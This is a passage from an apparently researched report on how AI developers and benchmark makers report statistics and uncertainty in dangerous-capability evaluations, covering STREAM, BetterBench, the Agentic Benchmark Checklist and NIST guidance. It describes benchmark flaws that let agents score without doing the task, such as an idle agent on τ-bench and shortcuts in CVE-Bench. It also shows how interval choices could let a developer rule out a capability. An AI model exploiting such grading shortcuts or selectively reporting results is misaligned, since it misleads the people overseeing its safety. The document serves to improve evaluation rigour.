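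No paper in either group complied fully. By the zero-success formula, the 95% upper bound on full compliance in the checklist group is about 0.9%. A single missing detail is enough to fail a paper, but the individual items hardly improved either. Only the description of how researchers housed and cared for the animals improved, rising from 52.1% of papers to 74.1%. The 95% interval for that increase is about 15 to 29 percentage points, so the trial was large enough to have detected big improvements in other items.

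Researchers in the checklist group filled in the checklist, but nobody made them change their papers to match it. Academic editors and reviewers did not know which group a paper was in, so they had no special reason to enforce the checklist.

The Nature journals went further in 2013 by making a checklist compulsory during revision. The NPQIP Collaborative (2019) compared papers from before and after the change. None of about 200 earlier papers on animal studies reported all of randomisation, blinding, sample-size calculations and exclusions, where relevant, but about one in six later papers did. Similar papers in other journals did not improve. The study was not randomised, and Nature had also relaxed its limits on the length of methods sections, which may account for some of the gain. This is still the most encouraging of the three results for reporting standards, and the editors of these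 journals did the most to enforce one. Nature's checklist also strongly influenced the one that NeurIPS used in 2019.

### What an editor can do that a company need not accept

Journals can enforce a checklist because researchers want to be published. A journal can refuse to publish a paper until it includes the sample size, and it can give the checklist to reviewers, who have the full manuscript. NeurIPS rejects papers submitted without its checklist. Under the rules reproduced in *Paper information checklist*, reviewers see the answers, and the final version is published with the paper.

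But NeurIPS is stricter about whether researchers answer the checklist's questions than about whether they report the results. The NeurIPS (2022) guidelines made the checklist one of several factors for reviewers to weigh, and researchers can answer "no" if they justify it. One sample justification in the current rules is that error bars "would be too computationally expensive". AI developers could reasonably say the same about running a long cyber evaluation ten more times, but not about calculating the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. That calculation needs only the results of a single run and almost no extra computation.

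Unless a law or contract requires otherwise, a company that publishes its own model report can choose which tests to include, refuse to show outside reviewers the results for each task, and release the model even if the report is incomplete. Mitchell and colleagues warned from the start that the accuracy of a model card "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)". They thought cards were unlikely to be standardised enough to prevent misleading results in the near future, and recommended outside audits as well.

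Public comparison can partly replace an editor's influence. Bommasani and colleagues describe how this worked for internet companies, which began publishing reports in 2010 on government demands for data and the removal of content. Campaign groups scored the companies, and high-scoring companies advertised their scores. By 2021, 88 technology companies had published such reports. But companies can also drop a reporting convention they adopted voluntarily. New voluntary reporting by the major platforms then fell steeply, and X, formerly Twitter, stopped updating its reports.

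Bommasani and colleagues conclude that outsiders should write the list of required information, and that a company should keep a field in its report even when it declines to fill it, preferably giving a reason. STREAM's 28 criteria follow the first recommendation. McCaslin and colleagues offer them both as a checklist for developers and as a tool for judging finished reports. Readers can then identify what a company left out, though no one can make the company supply it.

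## The STREAM standard for chemical and biological evaluations

STREAM grew out of a checklist by Luca Righetti, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). He wrote it in 2024 to analyse what developers report about tests of whether their models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Three lead authors separately expanded the checklist to cover common shortcomings they had seen in recent model reports, then merged their drafts. After comments from 23 outside experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies, McCaslin and colleagues published version 1 in August 2025. The eight authors include Righetti and Rishi Bommasani, who had earlier proposed Transparency Reports.

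Some of the people consulted worked for companies whose reports would be assessed against the standard. Their input made the standard more practical but also gave the companies some say in what outsiders may expect of them. McCaslin and colleagues adapted or removed criteria that reviewers considered too sensitive, but they do not list the removed criteria.

STREAM was drafted with four aims. First, a developer should be able to meet the standard only by being informative. Second, meeting it should take little more work than running a rigorous evaluation already does. Third, nobody should have to publish hazardous information or trade secrets. Fourth, different readers should give the same report similar grades. The second aim explains much of what the standard leaves out about statistics.

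### What the 28 criteria cover

Version 1 covers only benchmarks for chemical and biological capabilities. Many of its criteria would also be useful for red-teaming and uplift studies, but McCaslin and colleagues warn that they are not sufficient for either. The criteria fall into six groups:

| Group | Criteria | What the developer reports |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat each test relates to, any rule-out threshold, a sample question |
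| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Number and format of tasks, answer key, human or automated graders |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Version tested, active safeguards, methods for bringing out ability |
| Model performance | 3 | Scores, uncertainty, results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | A human comparison group, or a reason for not having one |
| Results interpretation | 5 | Conclusions, what would have changed them, forecasts, time for review, disagreements |

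No single evaluation has to meet all 28 criteria. Three of the grading criteria apply only to human graders and three only to automated ones, and neither set applies to multiple-choice tests. Three of the baseline criteria apply only to tests with a human comparison group, and the other two only to tests without one. Most evaluations therefore have between 19 and 23 applicable criteria.

STREAM requires the information to appear in the model report itself. If a developer uses a published benchmark and its report omits the number of questions, it loses the points even if the number is in the benchmark's own paper. McCaslin and colleagues want readers to have all the evidence in one place so that they don't miss anything important. Developers also often shorten or modify published tests, and then the original paper describes a different test from the one the model took. SecureBio, an outside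 evaluator, publishes its own reports alongside the developer's, but the details in them count towards the developer's grade only if the developer repeats them. There is a small exception for open-source testing software, which the developer only has to name.

### How a report earns points

Each criterion has a minimum requirement and a list of further details. A report that meets the minimum partially satisfies the criterion and earns 0.5 points. If it also includes all or most of the further details, it satisfies the criterion and earns 1 point. A report that doesn't meet the minimum earns 0, no matter how many of the further details it includes.

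An appendix breaks the criteria into short elements that a grader can check one at a time. A developer can earn the full point by reporting "all or most" of the listed details, even if it leaves out something important. For a test without fine-tuning, the further details on elicitation are how the developer designed the prompts, examples of them, the tools, the scaffolding, the computing limits and settings such as temperature. A developer that reported only the first four would have covered most of the list, but readers would not know how much computing the model was allowed to use.

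Some STREAM elements apply only in certain circumstances. For example, developers should report any problem with the human participants' motivation. Readers usually can't tell whether there was such a problem, so a developer can probably leave it out without consequence. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

STREAM gives no weights for its criteria and no formula for a total score. The grader marks each evaluation separately, except on the five criteria for interpreting results, which apply once to the whole report. The grader can then show all the grades in a chart. Anyone who wants a single percentage has to decide how to combine them. Suppose a report covers five multiple-choice tests with human baselines, each with 15 criteria of its own. If the report averages 0.4 on those and 0.9 on the five shared criteria, its overall score is 43% if the shared criteria count once, and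 about 53% if they count once per test.

Under STREAM's one rule for whole reports, a report is sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it satisfies every criterion, presumably meaning every criterion that applies. McCaslin and colleagues award half points to recognise honest but incomplete efforts. A chart is more useful than a percentage here because it shows which facts are missing.

Grades also depend on the grader. Five people tried a late draft on two real model reports, and McCaslin and colleagues clarified the wording afterwards. They do not report how often the five agreed, although they ask developers to report such agreement when people grade a model's answers. Reed and colleagues, who include two of STREAM's authors besides McCaslin, later applied the finished version and still found that some subjective judgment was unavoidable. For most evaluations, two of the three graded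 independently, then all three discussed the differences and settled the few remaining disagreements by majority vote.

### The four statistical criteria

These are the requirements for the numbers of tasks and runs, the scores and the uncertainty, as the appendix gives them:

| Criterion | Minimum (0.5 points) | Further details (1 point) |
|---|---|---|
| 2(i) Number of tasks | The number of unique tasks the model attempted | If they came from a longer test, the length of that test and how the developer chose the subset |
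| 4(i) Summary statistics | The most appropriate statistic for the test, in words or a chart | The figure in text, a table or a labelled chart; a reason for the choice if it isn't a mean success rate or similar |
| 4(ii) Uncertainty and runs | An appropriate measure of uncertainty, such as a standard error or a confidence interval, with the confidence level for an interval | The number of runs behind the statistics; the measure as a figure in text, a table or a labelled chart |
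| 4(iii) Alternative conditions | Whether the developer ran the test with major changes, and what happened if it did | Whether the report includes the highest score from any condition; whether the developer checked the training data for the test's content, and the result of any check |

A developer that uses a whole test earns the full point for 2(i) just by stating the number of tasks. For a long task that the model carries out in stages, the main text also requires the number of subtasks or another indication of size.

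Because of the order of the requirements in 4(ii), a report that gives "47.3%, 95% confidence interval 42.1% to 52.5%" without the number of runs earns half a point, while one that gives the mean and the number of runs but no interval earns nothing. AISI's statement that Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts would also earn nothing if a grader applied the criterion to a cyber test. But readers can calculate an exact interval from 6 of 10, and they can do very little with an interval of unknown origin. It would make more sense to award the half point for either the uncertainty or the raw counts.

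The main text and the appendix differ on 4(iii). In the main text, the further details are clearly labelled results for each alternative condition, or an explanation if the developer tried none. Different safeguards or tools count as alternative conditions, but changing only how the model generates its answers, such as by taking the best of five, usually does not. The requirements about the highest score and the training data appear only in the appendix. The appendix's version is more useful because a developer that has to confirm whether it is publishing its highest score can't omit the most worrying condition without disclosing it.

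### Thresholds, elicitation and the evidence that would change a conclusion

Under criterion 1(ii), a developer states whether a test could provide strong evidence that the model has or lacks a capability. For the full point, it also gives the scores that would count as such evidence, justifies them and states whether it set them before or after testing. If the test played no significant part in the safety assessment, the developer can earn the full point by saying so, which helps readers ignore unimportant scores. But the developer does not have to explain how the threshold relates to the uncertainty in the results. For example, "below 60%" could refer to the mean score or the whole confidence interval, and a model could pass under the first reading and fail under the second.

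The three elicitation criteria cover the model version, the safeguards that were active and any attempts to bypass them, and the methods used to bring out the model's full ability. The sample passage on safeguards shows the level of detail McCaslin and colleagues hope to see. In it, a fictional developer spends 240 person-hours developing 47 jailbreaking techniques (ways of tricking a model into answering), 39 ways to bypass its content filters, and three ways to recover knowledge it had trained the model to forget.

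Under criterion 6(ii), the developer describes the evidence that would have changed its overall conclusion, which usually depends on several tests, and especially the evidence that would have made the conclusion more worrying. In the sample passage, the developer would have moved the model to a higher risk level if at least three of five conditions held. These included a score above the expert average on at least two benchmarks and a rise of at least 30 percentage points in novices' success rate. To earn the full point, the developer must also state whether it registered the conditions in advance, either publicly or with a credible outsider.

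In the appendix, "state whether" means confirming either that something happened or that it didn't. A developer that registered nothing in advance can therefore still earn every point by saying so, because STREAM judges only the reporting.

### Scoring an invented summary

Suppose a developer publishes this account of a test:

> "The released model answered 40 questions from a university group's 200-question, multiple-choice test of virology troubleshooting. We used a plain prompt, took one answer per question in each run, and gave the model web search but no scaffolding. It averaged 52% (95% confidence interval 46% to 58%). Before testing, we decided that a score below 60%, the average for biology students, would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level ability."

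A grader who applied six of the criteria, using the appendix, would reach these results:

| Criterion | What the summary includes | What it lacks | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1(ii) Threshold | The threshold, a reason for it and when the developer set it | Nothing | 1 |
| 2(i) Number of tasks | 40 questions out of 200 | How the developer chose the 40 | 0.5 |
| 3(iii) Elicitation methods | The prompt style, the sampling method, the tools and the absence of scaffolding | How the developer designed the prompt, a sample prompt, the computing limit, the temperature | 0.5 |
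| 4(i) Summary statistics | A mean, in text | Nothing | 1 |
| 4(ii) Uncertainty and runs | An interval, with its confidence level | The number of runs | 0.5 |
| 4(iii) Alternative conditions | Nothing | Any statement about other conditions | 0 |

The summary scores 3.5 out of 6. A grader who followed the main text instead would take half a point off for 4(i), because the main text requires the developer to justify its choice of statistic even when it is an ordinary mean.

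The developer would raise its total to 4.5 just by adding that it chose the 40 questions at random and ran the test five times. Readers would then know that the subset was not deliberately easy or hard. They would also know enough to ask what the interval covers, although the developer would not have to tell them.

### Four error bars that earn the same point

Suppose the model's success rates on these questions are spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1, and the 40 questions concern ten laboratory protocols, with four questions about each. The developer could then calculate any of these 95% intervals from its five runs:

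| What the interval covers | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Variation between runs only | 46% to 58% |
| All 200 answers, treated as independent | 45% to 59% |
| Variation in the questions and the answers | 41% to 63% |
| The same, if success rates on questions about one protocol have a correlation of 0.5 | 37% to 67% |

Each of these would probably earn the full point for 4(ii) if the number of runs were added. Only the first two of the four lie entirely below the 60% threshold. A developer that needs to rule out a capability could therefore choose a method that lets it do so, and the standard would not require it to name the method.

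McCaslin and colleagues let the evaluator choose the measure "by default", but strongly encourage an explanation when the choice is unusual. The first two intervals in the table are common, so this encouragement would not apply to them. The standard also does not require evaluators to correct for related tasks or to calculate how large a difference the test could detect. A developer could earn the full point for 2(i) with a test of four questions, because McCaslin and colleagues give statistical power as a reason for reporting the number of tasks but leave readers to work out whether the test has enough.

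The rubric also has no rule for results with zero successes, for which the usual formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%. A strict grader could reject that interval as an "appropriate" measure of uncertainty, but a lenient one might accept it.

There are good reasons to leave some of this to developers. No single formula would suit tests as different as a multiple-choice quiz, a graded essay and a long task in a simulated laboratory. McCaslin and colleagues wanted developers to describe what they already do, and a long list of statistical requirements might have discouraged companies from using the standard. When McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers, they found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria, and they hope the checklist and template will save developers time.

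That argument is strongest against requiring extra runs or a larger test, which would cost money and make STREAM a standard for testing as well as reporting. It hardly applies to labeling the interval, because the developer already knows how it calculated the interval and can explain the method in one sentence. NeurIPS has asked researchers for this explanation since 2024. Correcting for related questions takes a little more work, but it needs only results the developer already has. Most of the problem would be fixed if 4(ii) also required developers to state which source of variation the interval covers and how they calculated it, and to report an upper bound whenever the model never succeeds.

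### Reasons for withholding details

Developers have three main reasons to keep details of a chemical or biological test out of a public report. The first is security, because a question about how to make a pathogen more dangerous may itself reveal dangerous information, as may the model's answer or a working jailbreak. The second is commercial, because the methods a company uses to improve its model's performance may be valuable to competitors. The third is contamination, because later models may learn the answers to published questions in training, and the test will then stop measuring ability.

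Redaction partly addresses the security problem. In STREAM's sample passage, the developer prints a question about modifying a pathogen but blacks out the pathogen's name and the characteristic to be changed. It replaces most of the model's answer with notes on what it removed, such as four protocol steps of about 600 words, and states that the question is in the 54th percentile for difficulty. Readers can see what kind of work the test requires and how long a good answer is, but they learn little about the quality of the grading because they can't check whether the answer is correct.

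Reed and colleagues point out that publishing one question from a private test carries a much lower risk of contamination than publishing the whole set. The risk is smaller still if the developer retires that question afterwards. To protect its own tests, SecureBio adds canary strings, which are distinctive pieces of text that help it find leaked questions, and keeps some tasks private. A model that does much better on the shared tasks than on the private ones may have seen the shared ones before.

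SecureBio also publishes only overall statistics, so that developers can't identify particular tasks and train for them. But this means outsiders can't calculate how much the success rate varies between tasks, which they need for the wider intervals in the table above. An evaluator can solve this without revealing any questions by publishing the between-task variance and, if the tasks fall into groups, the correlation within each group.

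People disagree about how much of an evaluation to keep secret. According to UK AISI, its Canadian counterpart has argued for being as open as possible about an evaluation's purpose and methods, while withholding hazardous datasets and jailbreaks. The AI industry is more cautious about sharing methods. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading developers, reserves in-depth evaluation methods for trusted networks in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, but allows public release of results from public benchmarks and a study's limitations.

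None of the three reasons justifies withholding basic statistics. It is hard to see how an attacker, a competitor or a future model could benefit from learning that a test had 40 questions, that the developer ran it five times or that the error bar did not account for the choice of questions. A developer can reasonably cite security for omitting a sensitive prompt, but readers should be suspicious if it does so for omitting the number of tasks.

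### What an attestation can replace

STREAM accepts an attestation in place of details that are too sensitive to publish even in part. The developer loses no points if it confirms in its report that it has shared the specific information with an independent party, and that party makes a relevant statement. When Reed and colleagues graded reports, they accepted an attestation only if the developer had said it left the details out because they were sensitive.

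McCaslin and colleagues define attestation only loosely. No element in the appendix specifies what an attestation must contain. A footnote on jailbreaks lets the developer omit the details if it has shared them with at least one outside party, but doesn't mention a statement from that party. A footnote on elicitation requires outsiders to vouch for the rigour of the work, which is a much larger claim than having seen a description of it. Vouching for rigour also means judging the quality of the test, which the standard otherwise avoids.

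One sample passage shows why the wording matters. Its invented developer puts significant weight on internal tests of 12 threat scenarios that it can't describe publicly. The developer adds that six government biosecurity experts reviewed its methods and confirmed its risk rating. The experts provide no statement of their own, so readers can't tell how long they spent, whether they saw the raw results or whether any of them had doubts.

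A better attestation for the 40-question test might read: "We read every prompt and a random 60 of the 200 transcripts over four days. The developer did not pay us. In those 60, we found no case where faulty software stopped the model from answering. We did not run the test ourselves." Readers could then be fairly confident that no more than eight of the 200 transcripts contained such a fault, because if nine or more had, a random sample of 60 would have missed them all less than 5% of the time. This limit does not cover faults the reviewers would not have recognised.

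An outsider's attestation can therefore stand in for hazardous or secret content if the outsider is competent and independent and had enough access. The report also needs to establish that the outsider met these conditions, but most of the evaluation reports that Staufer and colleagues examined did not do so. Without this information, readers have little more reason to trust the attestation than to trust the developer.

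Even a good attestation can't replace wide scrutiny. Public reporting is useful partly because a statistician, a virologist and a security researcher may each notice a different mistake, while one institute under time pressure may miss all three. An attestation that the developer "used appropriate statistics" also wouldn't let readers recalculate the interval or compare it with a different threshold. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that outside assessments can confirm a developer's evaluations and claims, but readers still need to know what those claims are and how uncertain they are.

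SecureBio has two rules that would strengthen reporting if other evaluators adopted them. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information from its reports, but they cannot make it remove unfavourable results. When SecureBio withholds something, it states whether the omission materially affects its conclusions. STREAM has no equivalent of this second rule.

### Later versions and other risks

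McCaslin and colleagues expected to revise STREAM and warned that version 1 might contain errors. Version 1 was still the latest when Reed and colleagues applied it in October 2025, and no second version or official extension to other risks appears to have followed.

GovAI has since published *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, which recommends that developers report how easily people can get round a model's safeguards and how the model performs when they do. It also recommends separate results for each major way a company offers the model, because a version for ordinary users may have different protections from one for approved scientists. STREAM covers safeguards only as a condition of the test, so a developer that followed both documents would give readers a much better idea of the remaining risk.

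Cyber evaluations would need more adaptation. The criteria on numbers of tasks, runs and alternative conditions could stay almost as they are, but the threat descriptions would have to change. Cyber tests also rely more on a few very long tasks, and a developer could satisfy 4(ii) with an interval from repeated attempts at a single simulated network.

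## BetterBench and other assessments of benchmark quality

STREAM graders read an AI developer's model report, which describes how one model did on a test, often one that somebody else built. BetterBench supplies some criteria for judging how well the test itself was built. Its reviewers read the paper, website and code that a benchmark's makers have published. They do not look at how AI developers later use the test, so a benchmark can do well on BetterBench and still appear in a model report that earns hardly any points from STREAM.

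### How BetterBench scores a benchmark

Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024), in *BetterBench*, drew up 46 criteria from the research literature and from interviews with more than 20 policymakers, AI developers, benchmark makers, researchers and users of AI models. The criteria follow four stages in the life of a benchmark. The last column of this table gives the average score of the 24 benchmarks they assessed:

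| Stage | Criteria | Examples | Average (out of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 14 | Define the ability the test measures; involve subject experts; give human and random scores | 10.8 |
| Implementation | 10 | Publish the evaluation code; provide a script that reproduces the results | 6.2 |
| Documentation | 19 | Explain where the data came from; discuss limitations; report statistical significance | 10.1 |
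| Maintenance | 3 | Check that the code still works; respond to users' complaints; name a contact | 9.6 |

A benchmark earns 15 points for fully meeting a criterion, 10 for partly meeting it, 5 if its makers mention the issue without dealing with it, and 0 if they ignore it. Reviewers skip criteria that do not apply. Reuel and colleagues regard an average of 10 or more as reasonably good.

For BetterBench, at least two reviewers assessed each benchmark independently and then agreed on a final score. A third reviewer could settle disputes but never had to. BetterBench does not report how often the first two scores matched, although one of its own criteria is that benchmark makers report a measure of agreement when people label the data.

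Reuel and colleagues give 40 practices and 25 benchmarks in the BetterBench abstract on the NeurIPS website, but 46 and 24 in the full paper and on BetterBench's own website. The abstract probably describes an earlier set of criteria, because a checklist in the paper's appendix still has 40 items. The six missing items all concern how benchmark makers document their data, such as how they cleaned and labelled it. Reuel and colleagues do not explain why the full paper covers one fewer benchmark.

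### Full marks for uncertainty

An appendix gives the scoring rule for statistical significance:

| Points | What the benchmark's makers did |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gave no significance test or measure of variation |
| 5 | Mentioned the need for one but did nothing about it |
| 10 | Put a limit on the variation to expect between training runs |
| 15 | Ran significance tests on the results of at least one model and gave variance bounds or another estimate of uncertainty, or stated that the benchmark is perfectly deterministic |

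The sentence for the 10-point level is garbled in the original, so its meaning is partly a guess.

Reuel and colleagues focus mainly on repeated runs. They advise makers to rerun the test with different random seeds or temperatures and publish the mean and variance, so that readers can tell whether the gap between two models is larger than the variation within each. But variation between runs doesn't reflect the chance involved in which tasks the makers chose, which STREAM's sample interval also left out. The exception for deterministic benchmarks makes this omission worse, because a test of only 20 tasks could earn 15 points if its makers stated that it gives identical results every time.

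None of the 46 criteria requires stating the number of tasks or the number of attempts at each. Outside the scored criteria, Reuel and colleagues recommend that a benchmark should reliably detect an improvement of 1%. That would take many questions. In Miller's example, with its arithmetic corrected, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 730 questions, so detecting a 1-point difference would take nine times as many, or about 6,600. TroubleshootingBench has 156 questions and ExploitBench has 41.

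### What the makers of 24 benchmarks left out

The developers of 14 of the 24 benchmarks neither tested the same model more than once nor reported statistical significance or uncertainty. The average score on the statistical criterion was 5.62 out of 15. If those 14 benchmarks scored zero, the other ten averaged about 13.5, which would mean that developers who addressed uncertainty at all generally met the criterion.

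The average for replication scripts was even lower, at 3.75. Seventeen benchmarks had no easy-to-run script for reproducing the original results, and four had one that reproduced only some of them.

MMLU, the general-knowledge test, scored lowest overall, at 5.5. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, scored 11.0. Reuel and colleagues point out that the announcements of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini included results from both tests without mentioning the difference in quality. They suggest that AI developers cite a benchmark's BetterBench score next to the model's result.

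These findings describe the benchmarks as they stood in 2024. Makers can ask for a reassessment, and anyone can submit a new benchmark.

### Using BetterBench for dangerous capabilities

None of the 24 benchmarks that BetterBench first assessed was devoted to chemical weapons, biological weapons or hacking. The closest were probably GPQA and HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems on which Chen and colleagues tested Codex. BetterBench's online database has since expanded, and users can filter it by name, rating or tag. The tags cover safety, capabilities, language models, reinforcement learning and agents, so anyone looking for a virology or hacking test has to search by name.

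Several of BetterBench's criteria would suit dangerous-capability tests well. Benchmark developers earn points for adding canary strings, including a way to detect whether a model has trained on the test, and explaining which conclusions a score does and does not support. To get full marks for reporting human performance, they must also explain how they measured it and whether the participants were experts, but they don't have to report the number of participants.

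Other criteria suit dangerous-capability tests poorly, because Reuel and colleagues designed them for public benchmarks. A virology test loses no points for having private questions if evaluators can access them, but it scores 0 for evaluation code if its makers do not publish the code. A test that relies entirely on human graders also scores 0 for automatic evaluation, even though a virologist may be the best judge of an unusual protocol. Reuel and colleagues suggest that regulators could accept only benchmarks above a certain score as proof of compliance. For biological weapons, that rule would favour public tests, whose answers later models may have learned in training.

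BetterBench's equal weighting is a problem for readers who care mainly about uncertainty, because statistical significance counts as much as comments in the code. If all 46 criteria applied and counted equally, a benchmark with no estimate of uncertainty could still average 14.7 out of 15. Reuel and colleagues accept that makers could choose to meet only the easy criteria, but reply that the resulting benchmark would still be better than one that met none. That is reasonable advice for makers, but much less useful to someone deciding whether a score of 40% rules out a dangerous capability. That reader should ignore the total and look up the individual criteria.

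Reuel and colleagues also do not assess whether a test measures what it claims to measure, because they think subject experts would have to judge that in depth. A virology quiz could score well for its definitions, code and licence and still provide little evidence of whether a novice could grow a virus.

### Tests that an idle agent can pass

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, looked more closely at how scores go wrong in tests of AI agents, which are models that use tools and take many steps to complete a task. Their Agentic Benchmark Checklist covers task validity, outcome validity and reporting. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if, and only if, it has the ability in question. Outcome validity means that the software records a success if, and only if, the agent succeeded.

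They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks, including Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. Seven had flaws in task validity and seven in outcome validity. None met every reporting criterion, and the makers of eight did not acknowledge weaknesses in the benchmarks' design or implementation.

One of the ten, τ-bench, includes simulated airline customers. In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the software records a success if the agent leaves the booking database unchanged. An agent that does nothing therefore scores 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Repeated runs would not expose the flaw, because the idle agent gets the same score every time. Its standard deviation is zero, which would look excellent under BetterBench's rule on uncertainty.

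Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, a hacking benchmark that some of them had helped to build. One type of attack extracts information from a database by making it pause and timing the delay. The benchmark checked for the pause command in the database's log, but the command can appear there without running, so agents could pass without carrying out the attack. This flaw inflated performance by 32.5%. In another attack, the agent had to make a website contact a forbidden server. The researchers became suspicious when agents kept passing in trial runs, and found that the agents could contact the server directly. When the researchers closed this shortcut, success rates fell by 10%.

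For a rule-out claim, a score that is too low is worse than one that is too high, and Zhu and colleagues also found a case of this in OSWorld, which tests whether agents can operate a computer. Changes to websites had broken 13 of its 46 web-browsing problems. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered one agent's score on that section by 28 percentage points, which is about the largest drop that 13 broken problems could cause. A developer that ruled out a capability whenever a model scored below 75% on those problems would clear every model, however capable.

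The reporting part of the checklist covers measures of statistical significance, guidance on interpreting the results, comparisons with suitable baselines, and estimates of how much any unavoidable flaw affects the score. For example, benchmark makers who suspect errors in their answer key could have experts check 100 randomly chosen answers. If the experts found four mistakes, the makers could report an error rate of 4%, with a Wilson 95% interval of about 2% to 10%. AI developers could then allow for those errors when they set a threshold.

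### Uncertainty in 445 benchmark papers

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, studied construct validity, the extent to which a test measures what it claims to measure. Reuel and colleagues had left this question to subject experts. Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences, nearly all published as such benchmarks became common in the years up to 2024. Of these papers, 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

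Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In BetterBench's sample, the makers of 10 of the 24 benchmarks (42%, Wilson 95% interval 24% to 61%) had addressed uncertainty in some way, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Reuel and colleagues deliberately chose widely used benchmarks, whose makers may be more careful, and their figure also includes makers who only repeated the test.

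Bean and colleagues' figures on sampling matter just as much for error bars, because the usual interval assumes randomly drawn tasks. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used any random sampling, and 7.0% relied on it entirely. At least some tasks in 27.0% of the benchmarks were chosen because they were easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators and so uses convenient numbers. A model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers. An interval calculated from such questions could be mathematically correct and still miss the model's true success rate on ordinary arithmetic.

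Their checklist asks makers to report the sample size and justify its statistical power, and to give uncertainty estimates for all the main scores. This is stricter than BetterBench, which does not ask for the sample size and is satisfied with uncertainty for one model. The three assessments compare as follows:

| | BetterBench | Agentic Benchmark Checklist | Bean and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
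| Benchmarks assessed | 24 | 10 | 445 |
| Statistical requirement | Significance tests and an estimate of uncertainty for at least one model | Measures of statistical significance | Sample size, a justification of its power, and uncertainty for all main scores |
| People | Human score and how the makers obtained it | Suitable baselines | Description of any human raters |
| Finding | 14 of 24 had no repeated tests, significance or uncertainty | None of 10 met every reporting criterion | 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests |

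Bean and colleagues, unlike the BetterBench team, report how well their reviewers agreed. A second person reviewed 46 of the papers, and agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, so individual percentages could be somewhat inaccurate. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review and those published in specialised journals. Many dangerous-capability tests fall into one of these groups, and their makers may be better or worse than academics at reporting uncertainty.

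Researchers can also check construct validity empirically by testing whether scores on a benchmark correlate with scores on similar benchmarks and not with scores on unrelated ones. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts this method to 56 benchmarks. If scores on a virology test correlated as strongly with mathematics scores as with scores on other virology tests, the test would be weak evidence of a model's ability in virology in particular.

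### A well-documented benchmark in a poor report

Even when a benchmark is well documented, readers of a model report depend on the AI developer to describe how it used the benchmark. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 tasks from professional capture-the-flag competitions, in which teams break into systems to find hidden pieces of text. Cybench's website defines four measures: the share of tasks a model solves without guidance, the share it solves when guided through intermediate steps called subtasks, the average share of subtasks it completes, and the hardest task it solves, judged by how long the fastest human team took. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Cybench* page adds results for eight models on every task.

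Now suppose that an AI developer's model report contains only this sentence: "The model scored 35% on Cybench, below our threshold of 50%." Any of these tests could be behind it:

| What the developer did | Result | What a reader could conclude if told |
|---|---|---|
| Made one unguided attempt at each of the 40 tasks | 14 solved | The Wilson 95% interval is 22% to 50.5%, so it just includes the threshold |
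| Made one unguided attempt at each of the 20 tasks that worked with its software | 7 solved | The interval is 18% to 57%, and the missing tasks may have been easier |
| Made five unguided attempts at each of the 40 tasks and counted any success | 14 solved | The model succeeds less often on a single attempt, but a more persistent attacker might solve more tasks |
| Made one attempt at each of the 40 tasks and averaged the share of subtasks completed | 35% of subtasks | The model may have completed anywhere from none to 14 of the tasks |

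Readers can't tell from the Cybench website which row is right, because only the developer knows. STREAM therefore requires developers to give the details in the model report itself, especially when they have changed a test, as with the virology test that OpenAI's models took in an easier format.

The makers' documentation becomes useful once the developer supplies the missing facts. For instance, the 40 tasks come from four competitions, and tasks from the same competition may resemble each other. If there were about ten tasks per competition, with a correlation of 0.1 within each, the 40 tasks would count as about 21 independent ones, and the margin of error around 35% would grow from about 15 percentage points to about 20. A reader could look for such a correlation in the results of the eight earlier models, although four competitions are too few to estimate it well.

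For the first row of the table, an adequate report would need only two sentences: "The model solved 14 of Cybench's 40 tasks (35%), with one unguided attempt at each and no changes to the tasks. The Wilson 95% interval is 22% to 50.5%, treating the tasks as independent, so this test alone does not rule out a success rate of 50%." Because Cybench's tasks are already public, the developer could also publish the result for each task to allow paired comparisons with the earlier models.

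## Guidance and legal duties from governments, industry and evaluators

A government could require AI developers to add two sentences about tasks and attempts to their model reports, which a benchmark's makers cannot do. Industry groups and outside evaluators could at least make it unusual to omit them. All three have now published documents on the subject. Some of the guidance is specific about statistics, but it is voluntary. The binding laws require descriptions and summaries but not the numbers.

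### Voluntary guidance from NIST and its partners abroad

NIST, the US standards agency, released the first public draft of its voluntary guidance on automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the main audience as technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI systems, including developers, companies that deploy AI and outside evaluators. One of the draft's three sections covers the analysis and reporting of results.

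The comment period for NIST AI 800-2 closed on 31 March 2026, and NIST does not appear to have issued a final version since, so a developer that claims to follow it is following a draft that may change. NIST does not present its list of practices as settled, since it asked commenters which were established and which were only emerging. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) put forward research on how reliably AI agents perform, which an average score can hide.

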